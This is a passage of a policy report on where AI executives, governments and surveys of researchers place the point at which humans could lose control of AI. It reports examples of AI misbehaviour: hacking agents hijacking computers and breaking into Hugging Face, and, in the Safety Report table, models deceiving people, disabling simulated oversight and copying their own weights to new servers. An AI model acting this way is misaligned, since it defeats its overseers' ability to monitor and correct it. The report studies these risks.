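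Creating a botnet requires much less capability than a country of geniuses would have. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines with no intelligence of its own. The agents in the Palisade experiment needed a powerful chip in every computer they hijacked, but a swarm would not, because the model could run on a few good machines and control the rest with ordinary malicious software. The model would need to be very good at hacking and recovering from countermeasures, but it could be bad at biology or novel-writing. Taking over "the entire internet" would go far beyond infecting millions of machines, though, and Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at either the scale or the 6 to 12 months.

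He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought models were capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reached "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk.

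### Did his danger point move?

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation that included a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. He called such self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and thought AI might soon be capable of it. The table compares his statements during the year.

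| 2026 | Capability | What he feared | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Millions of copies, each above Nobel level in most fields | AI takes over the world | Possibly within 1–2 years |
| June | AI that resembles nuclear material more than aircraft | A threat to humanity itself | "Perhaps relatively soon" |
| September | A swarm more capable than the Hugging Face agents and just as misaligned | AI takes over the internet | 6–12 months |
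| November | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | Progress that people can't follow or correct | The near future |

His date for powerful AI hardly changed during the year. In January he put the earliest date at early 2027, and in June he thought powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving at the same rate for another year or two. In 2024 he had said it could come as early as 2026, so his earliest date is now about a year later.

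Nothing he wrote later suggests that a system well short of the country of geniuses could take over the world, so that danger point didn't move either. But in September he added a lower danger point for a smaller disaster. Anyone who quotes the "6 to 12 months" as his forecast of when AI could overpower humanity is attaching the September date to the larger disaster he warned about in January.

The role of research automation in his argument also changed. In January he cited it mainly as a reason to expect powerful AI soon. By November he wanted the law to restrain it directly, by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which stops a chain reaction from speeding up.

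Even then, he didn't think capability alone determined whether developers would lose control of a model. In Part 2 he wrote that this depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with most of that, and differ from him mainly in how much they trust ordinary institutions to act in time.

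### Wang and Altman in November 2026

In a post called "Superintelligence is arriving" on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, described two points at which he thought people could lose control of AI. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, found with Claude's help. Wang argued that AI would soon automate AI research because such research is much less demanding than that proof. He found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control as superintelligence*). He thought the same of AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (NDTV, *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence', Humans Losing Control*, 2026). He gave no date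 for either, though he thought people's choices over the next year would matter greatly.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, since nobody controls a process that nobody constrains. Knowing how much constraint is enough would be more informative. The second is hard to test because nobody has a scale on which one mind is a thousand times smarter than another. Wang also said nothing about the long range of superhuman ability below that point. His argument from the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as intelligence, and Wang himself listed experimentation among the remaining gaps.

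Wang also said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. A deliberate handover would still be loss of control in the Safety Report's sense if people couldn't reverse it, even if the systems behaved well.

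On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far enough beyond human understanding. In 2015, Altman had instead feared a machine that was indifferent to people. He now called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full. He said the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but gave no date.

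If he is right, solving alignment would not remove the danger, which is a bigger change than any in Amodei's essays. The idea resembles passive loss of control because people could get anything they asked for from such a system without understanding enough to judge whether they should have asked for it.

OpenAI proposed to set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If a model typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score is better. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki, who had presented the idea a week earlier, admitted that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The article also reported that the essay didn't specify where the first limit should be or who would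 enforce it.

Another problem with perplexity is that it can rank OpenAI's models against one another but can't show how much smarter than people any of them is. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at next-word prediction than even fairly small language models, which nobody would call superintelligent. OpenAI's suggestion to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the models is more promising, because it concerns control directly.

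### The statements grouped by danger point

| Danger point | Who has named it | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| AI that copies itself and escapes, or a swarm of hacking agents | Altman (2023), Amodei (September 2026) | Amodei: 6–12 months |
| AI that builds its successors | Suleyman, Clark and Kaplan (2025); Pachocki, Amodei and Wang (2026) | Suleyman: 5–10 years; Kaplan: a decision between 2027 and 2030; Amodei: the near future |
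| AI that overtakes the most capable people | Kaplan (2025), Amodei (January 2026) | Amodei: possibly 1–2 years |
| AI far beyond people | Altman (2015 and 2026), OpenAI (2023), Musk (2025), Wang (2026) | OpenAI: possibly this decade; Musk: about 2029 |
| Danger acknowledged, but no level named | Hassabis, Zuckerberg | None for loss of control |

Altman, Kaplan and Wang have each named two danger points, and Amodei has named three. Naming several isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone can fear self-improving AI because of what it would lead to, as Daniel might, and different danger points can involve different disasters, such as a swarm that wrecks the internet and a swarm that rules the world. But a speaker who names several danger points can also claim to have been right about whichever one AI reaches first.

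Up to 2023, most of these statements were about machines far more capable than people, but since 2025 most have been about automated AI research. The companies are now trying to build this, so the shift could reflect better information or just what executives spend their days thinking about.

### Do the warnings serve the people who make them?

Critics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise the product or help companies get rules that suit them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read Amodei's September essay, although he takes Amodei at his word. The timing does look suspicious, because Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a share sale. By the end of November it had listed at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

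The timing of these warnings suggests that advertising doesn't fully explain them. Altman published his before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was writing about AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither invented the worry to sell shares, though each could still choose when to repeat it and how strongly.

A securities filing is more reliable than an essay because a company can face legal action for misleading investors, though companies also list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Days later METR, an outside group with extensive access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified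 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on chips had grown even faster. METR's estimate still gives some support to the acceleration Amodei described, but METR didn't test his claim about where that acceleration leads.

The charge about rules is harder to assess because the rules would have different effects. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that requirements only rich laboratories can meet would let them shut out newcomers. That is a fair objection to expensive audits, even if small companies are exempt, since an exempt company would face the full cost as soon as it became a serious rival. Amodei has also asked for antitrust waivers so that AI companies can coordinate on safety, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO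 Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Such waivers would also suit the companies commercially, since competitors in any industry would like permission to agree on how fast to compete.

The waiting period, by contrast, would hold back the leading company most, because it would apply to models that advance the frontier. A company that was still catching up might never have to wait. This would be a strange rule for Anthropic to propose if it wanted rules only to protect its lead.

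Hot Air, a partisan opinion column, makes a more personal accusation, that the outside evaluators would come from organisations tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders. This claim needs checking for each organisation. Even if it is false, a law barring evaluators from having financial or family ties to the companies they inspect would be sensible, and it would not weaken Amodei's proposal.

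The opposite reading is that the warnings go against the speakers' interests. The best evidence for this is what companies have given up. Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay used up half of it. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Altman put off selling shares until 2027 to concentrate on safety. These are real sacrifices, but the public has only the companies' word for their size. A delay could also suit a company that was short of chips or had security work to finish anyway.

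Some people who have left these companies, and have no product to promote, give a similar account. According to the Korea Times, Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many colleagues wanted to do right by the world but felt that their companies were trapped in a race. His account supports the view that the warnings are sincere. It also suggests that a sincere executive may keep building the technology he warns about because he expects someone less careful to build it if he stops.

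Executives' proposals stop short of what their warnings might seem to justify. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require of everyone. He opposes a pause altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Amodei's preference for his own proposal over Casar's doesn't show whether his warnings are sincere, because a cynic and a sincere competitor would both prefer it.

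The executives' interests may influence where they put the danger point more than whether they believe in one. Almost all of them put it slightly or far above the models they currently sell, so their companies can warn about the next product while selling the current one. They may be right, since no system has yet escaped for good. But an executive would lose a lot of money by concluding that a product already on sale had passed the danger point, and Huang, who sells the chips, would lose money by admitting that there was one.

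## 2023 to 2026: where governments and official reports put the danger

Most official texts describe a kind of harm or list some worrying abilities, but don't give a level of capability at which AI would become dangerous. One might expect governments to name such a level more freely than AI companies do, since they have no models to sell, and they could also make it binding.

### The International AI Safety Report

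The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared summary of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition, advised by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the governments don't have to agree with its contents.

| Edition | Current systems | Abilities needed for loss of control | Expert opinion |
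|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | No significant risk, because their abilities are too limited | Several that would raise the risk, including autonomous replication | Some think loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some think it unlikely but severe enough to consider |
| January 2025 | Lack the necessary abilities, despite modest advances | A longer list, including AI development, hacking and general research ability | Varies greatly on how likely it is within several years |
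| February 2026 | Early signs of the abilities, but no immediate risk | Seven main abilities, used in combination | Varies greatly on likelihood, with no agreement on the level required |

The judgment about current systems barely changed in almost two years, although the systems improved a great deal. The first two editions described it as something experts broadly agreed on. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reached much the same judgment but did not claim broad agreement. Two shorter updates came out between the last two editions, the first on new capabilities and the second, the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management.

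The table below gives the seven abilities from the 2026 edition, with the evidence that Bengio and colleagues had for each.

| Ability | What it means | Evidence by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, using tools and delegating tasks despite obstacles | Agents reliably finished some half-hour coding tasks but lost track of longer ones |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | A game-playing AI excused its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend |
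| Theory of mind | Inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | The chapter describes no experiment |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its setting | Models regularly recognised tests as tests |
| Oversight evasion | Getting around or disabling monitoring | Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to act or believe something | In experiments, AI-written text could influence people as much as human writing did |
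| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself | In a laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to new servers |

Bengio and colleagues write that experts do not agree on "exactly what combination or level of capabilities" loss of control would require. They also find it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory safeguards are justified. Even if experts agreed on thresholds, the abilities might interact in ways that made it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. For example, a model that is fairly good at both deceiving people and recognising tests could be more dangerous than one that is excellent at deception but cannot tell when it is being tested.

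The 2026 table omits AI development and hacking, which were on the January 2025 list. The chapter still discusses hacking as a way for AI to resist removal, and automated AI research as something that could speed up loss of control. Reading the table as an official list of dangerous capabilities would therefore leave out automated AI research, which companies' own policies treat as the greatest threat to control.

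After the break-in at Hugging Face, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less reassuring about current systems. Its members wrote that stopping the agents was no assurance that people can reliably control such agents today. The panel defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, so this isn't quite a reversal of the February judgment. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for severe loss of control, but the panel says this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

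The UK AI Security Institute can test models itself, so it is unusually well placed to estimate the capability level at which control would fail. It publishes success rates on tasks such as replication but hasn't converted them into such a threshold. In late 2026 it warned British policymakers that methods for monitoring models were advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to *AI safety* from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI. If that is right, the threshold could fall even if models become no more capable than the institute expected, because people would be worse at noticing trouble.

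### Declarations and laws

| Text | What it names | Level or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Issues of control" in the most advanced general-purpose models, with possibly catastrophic results | A type of harm |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Models that evade human oversight, for instance by replicating without permission | An ability, but not how much of it |
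| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | People unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A type of harm; each company sets its own levels |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control | A type of harm, with a list of behaviours |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A model that evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | An amount of harm |

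The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, gives a rough capability level. It places the "particular" safety risks in general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. Governments thought they should start paying attention at that level, but nobody claimed that control would fail there. Many models that anyone can now download would meet that level.

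Six months later, in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that came closer to a danger point that experts had described. Its wording on AI replicating without human approval resembles the red line that scientists had proposed in Beijing that March, although China did not sign. The signatories also wanted to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement, in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

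The EU code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. Signatories must define "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. European regulators left the choice of levels to the companies, so one company could set its tier where AI doubles the pace of research, another could set it where AI makes research five times faster, and both could comply.

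SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control that causes death or injury. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reporting such deception could expose a problem before it does much damage, but only if the developer notices the deception.

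Both laws set exact thresholds for the computation used in training, which determine which companies have extra legal duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Companies have already trained models above 10²⁶ operations, which is a ten-thousandth of the 10³⁰ in Karnofsky's calculation about human-level AI.

China's framework, a non-binding document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI might make unexpected leaps in intelligence. It proposes grading risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent the system is. Apart from self-awareness, the behaviours it lists overlap with those Western evaluators look for.

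### Washington: no guardrails, or a ban

Donald Trump has objected mainly to rules on AI. In a speech at the UN in September 2026, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. Two months later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has not said how capable AI would have to be for watching it to no longer be enough. The main federal measure he had signed before the summit was a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

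Some of his advisers have attacked the warnings more directly. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. They predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, he argued, but the leading models had similar scores. Those similar scores are decent evidence against Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage, at least up to 2025. They don't address the worry about millions of ordinary copies, and several companies could still reach a dangerous level at about the same time.

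The opposite position in Washington is a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act at the start of September 2026 and gave more details three weeks later. Descriptions of what the act would ban differ significantly.

- Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control, as quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).
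- An early summary, quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- The sponsors' later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that is able to destroy or disempower humanity.

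The early summary would ban an AI exactly as good as skilled people at most office work, but the later announcement might allow it. The early summary bans something close to human-level AI and calls it superintelligence. The last clause of the later announcement avoids choosing a level by banning any system that turns out to be capable enough, but a company would need some way to know that before it finished building the system.

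The sponsors also wanted to stop AI from replacing humans in developing new AI, and to have a new federal department supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill therefore combined several experts' danger points. Its vague boundaries matter more because it includes prison terms of up to 20 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of AI companies endorsed it. In November, after Alexandr Wang published his essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for Congress to ban superintelligence.

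### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks. Attendees recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They became interested in an emergency channel again in 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

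By then Chinese President Xi Jinping had also called for people to keep control of AI, according to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*. In September he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

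The White House calls its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump preferred the term, and American officials use it for AI in general, including systems already on the market, so the name is not evidence that both governments see superintelligence as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

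In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's, since it did little economic damage. Both are standards for incidents, so they would apply regardless of how capable the agent was.

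Bessent has made two statements about control since September. In a speech reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Later that month he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement also concerns what commanders choose to delegate, which matters most for passive loss of control, and it wouldn't stop a system that had escaped.

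### Thresholds that governments have left blank

On the day the UN panel published its brief, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and, in the words of the UN secretary-general's statement of support, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*).

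This is the clearest sign that many governments accept the idea of a danger point. But the leaders left the thresholds for later negotiations, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and neither the United States nor China signed. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in Paris on 10 November, also stresses shared responsibility, on the grounds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

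No major government has adopted any expert's danger point. The Seoul signatories borrowed the idea of replication, and regulators in Europe and California rely on companies to choose their own levels. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would put something like an expert danger point into law, and its sponsors have described that point in at least three ways.

Officials have good reasons to hesitate. Their scientific advisers told them that experts disagree about the level, and a number written into law can go out of date as quickly as the Bletchley benchmark did. A law triggered by harm avoids both problems, and it works for failures that people can contain, because they can investigate the first incident and prevent the next. It offers much less protection against a permanent loss of control, because the harm might come after the last chance to act.

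## 2016 to 2026: what surveys of experts asked and found

Most of the surveys below asked when AI would reach some level of ability or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. A few asked about related beliefs, such as whether people can always switch AI off. None asked researchers how capable AI must be before people could lose control of it, which a survey could do by describing several levels of ability and asking for the risk at each one.

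### Dates for human-level AI

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked when human-level machines and superintelligence would arrive. In their letter to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everyone replied, but only 29 did. They also told recipients that Bostrom would use the answers in his book *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who disagreed with him.

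AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run the largest series of surveys, which go to people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 people responded, about 22% of the 1,634 researchers in the sample that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents (about 17% of those contacted), and the 2023 survey had 2,778 (about 15%). Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are comparable over time.

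*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. This sounds like nearly the same question, but the 50% date was 2116.

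The form of the question also affected the answers. Some people gave a year for each of three probabilities, and their 50% date for the first question was 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of three future dates, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Because small changes in wording move the date by decades, an expert who thinks control fails at human-level AI can't use the survey to work out how much time is left.

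In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of these, the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude's help, was announced three years later. If the proof is correct and Claude did enough of the work to count, the forecast was about 24 years too late.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a narrower ability, completing long software tasks at an 80% success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more by 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put the date at 2028, and the median member of the public at 2037. These predictions are much easier to check later, but they don't show whether the forecasters think an AI that can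 do a day's programming would be hard to control.

### The question about losing control

AI Impacts came closest to this report's question in its surveys of 2022 and 2023. It asked some respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% in both years. In 2023, when 661 people answered, the mean was 19.4%.

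Another group answered a broader question about the probability that "future AI advances" of any kind would cause the same outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across their 1,321 answers. The median should have been at least as high as the narrower question's, because extinction caused by an inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, but it was lower. The narrower question's mention of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

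Neither question specifies how advanced the AI is. Ruth and Daniel, the hypothetical experts, could both answer 10% and appear to agree, even though Ruth puts the danger point at replication and Daniel puts it at superintelligence. The questions also cover only the probability of the worst outcomes, so they leave out any loss of control that people survive with most of their power intact.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. The audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a version of the broader question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Such an audience is not typical, but the people who answer AI Impacts' surveys may not be either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Sandkühler,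 Stewart and colleagues found, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply.

AI Impacts published the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. The title suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. The answers come from the 2024 survey, so they predate most of the replication experiments and all the break-ins of 2026. AI Impacts describes the series as covering the timing of human-level AI, the speed of progress, and how good or bad the consequences may be. An expert could answer questions on all of these without saying at what capability level AI would become dangerous.

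### Scenarios and levels

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance, and they published the results in 2021. They invited 135 people, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was. These included a takeover by a superintelligent system, the two slower failures that Christiano described in 2019, war, and misuse. No scenario was a clear favourite. Respondents disagreed widely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. A clear favourite would have been indirect evidence about the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, because the superintelligence scenario requires much more capable AI than Christiano's do.

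Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about capability levels. They sought respondents in AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence, online forums and conferences, but give no response rate. Seventy-nine people rated how likely each of 47 possible future conditions was, and 42 rated the "overall impact" they would expect each to have on society and security. Four of the conditions were levels of capability, which respondents scored from 0 to 1.

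| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays close to its 2022 level | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| AI grows more powerful and handles many kinds of cognitive task | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Many interacting systems reach human or superhuman ability in several fields | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| One system matches people in every field and can improve itself to superintelligence | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The jump to 0.74 in the last row suggests a danger point but doesn't identify it, because the condition combines human-level AI, self-improvement and superintelligence, and a respondent might have been worried about any of them. More surprisingly, the third row shows that respondents expected less impact from superhuman systems in several fields than from AI that hardly improved. They may have found many specialised systems reassuring, or understood "impact" in different ways.

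Respondents' other ratings suggest that they thought the speed of the transition and companies' safety standards mattered as well as capability. Impact scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 across levels of capability. For speed, they ranged from 0.20 for a slow transition to 0.88 for a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or less. For safety standards, they ranged from 0.12 for the strongest to 0.79 for standards in decline. Only 42 people rated impact, so these differences are suggestive at best, but they fit the view that the same system can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another.

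In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sorted experts' published statements into three camps. One camp expects people to lose control of superintelligence, another expects whoever builds it first to control it and dominate everyone else, and the third expects AI to take over a lot of human work without overturning civilisation. Amadori and colleagues claim that virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon also thinks people couldn't control it unless they solved alignment first.

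That is a claim about a capability level, but the paper isn't a survey, because Amadori and colleagues didn't draw a sample or ask everyone the same question. They also defined two of the three camps in terms of superintelligence, so their method would tend to miss experts who expect control to fail earlier. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

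### Tools or agents?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements, five of which bear on control, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
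|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

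The safety researchers stand out, but Field's percentages for each occupation are consistent with only eight of them, alongside 57 academics and 14 people in industry. Most of the eight came from one fellowship programme.

The third statement comes closest to describing a danger point. About half of the respondents agreed that AI will develop drives of its own once it is "sufficiently advanced", but each could decide how advanced that was. The answers therefore show that many researchers believe there is such a level, but not where they would put it.

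Field found that people who expected future AI to be a tool also tended to think that they could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view. Someone who holds the first view has little reason to name a capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, so a survey that asked for one would need to let people answer "none".

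Respondents also rated how well they knew some ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence (the idea behind the second premise of the classic argument) well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. In the abstract, Field gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. For scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, 58% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

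Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments more than from disagreement with them, but the evidence is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Field tested the effect of reading directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. The texts may have been too short to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their views if they knew the arguments.

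### Who should set the thresholds?

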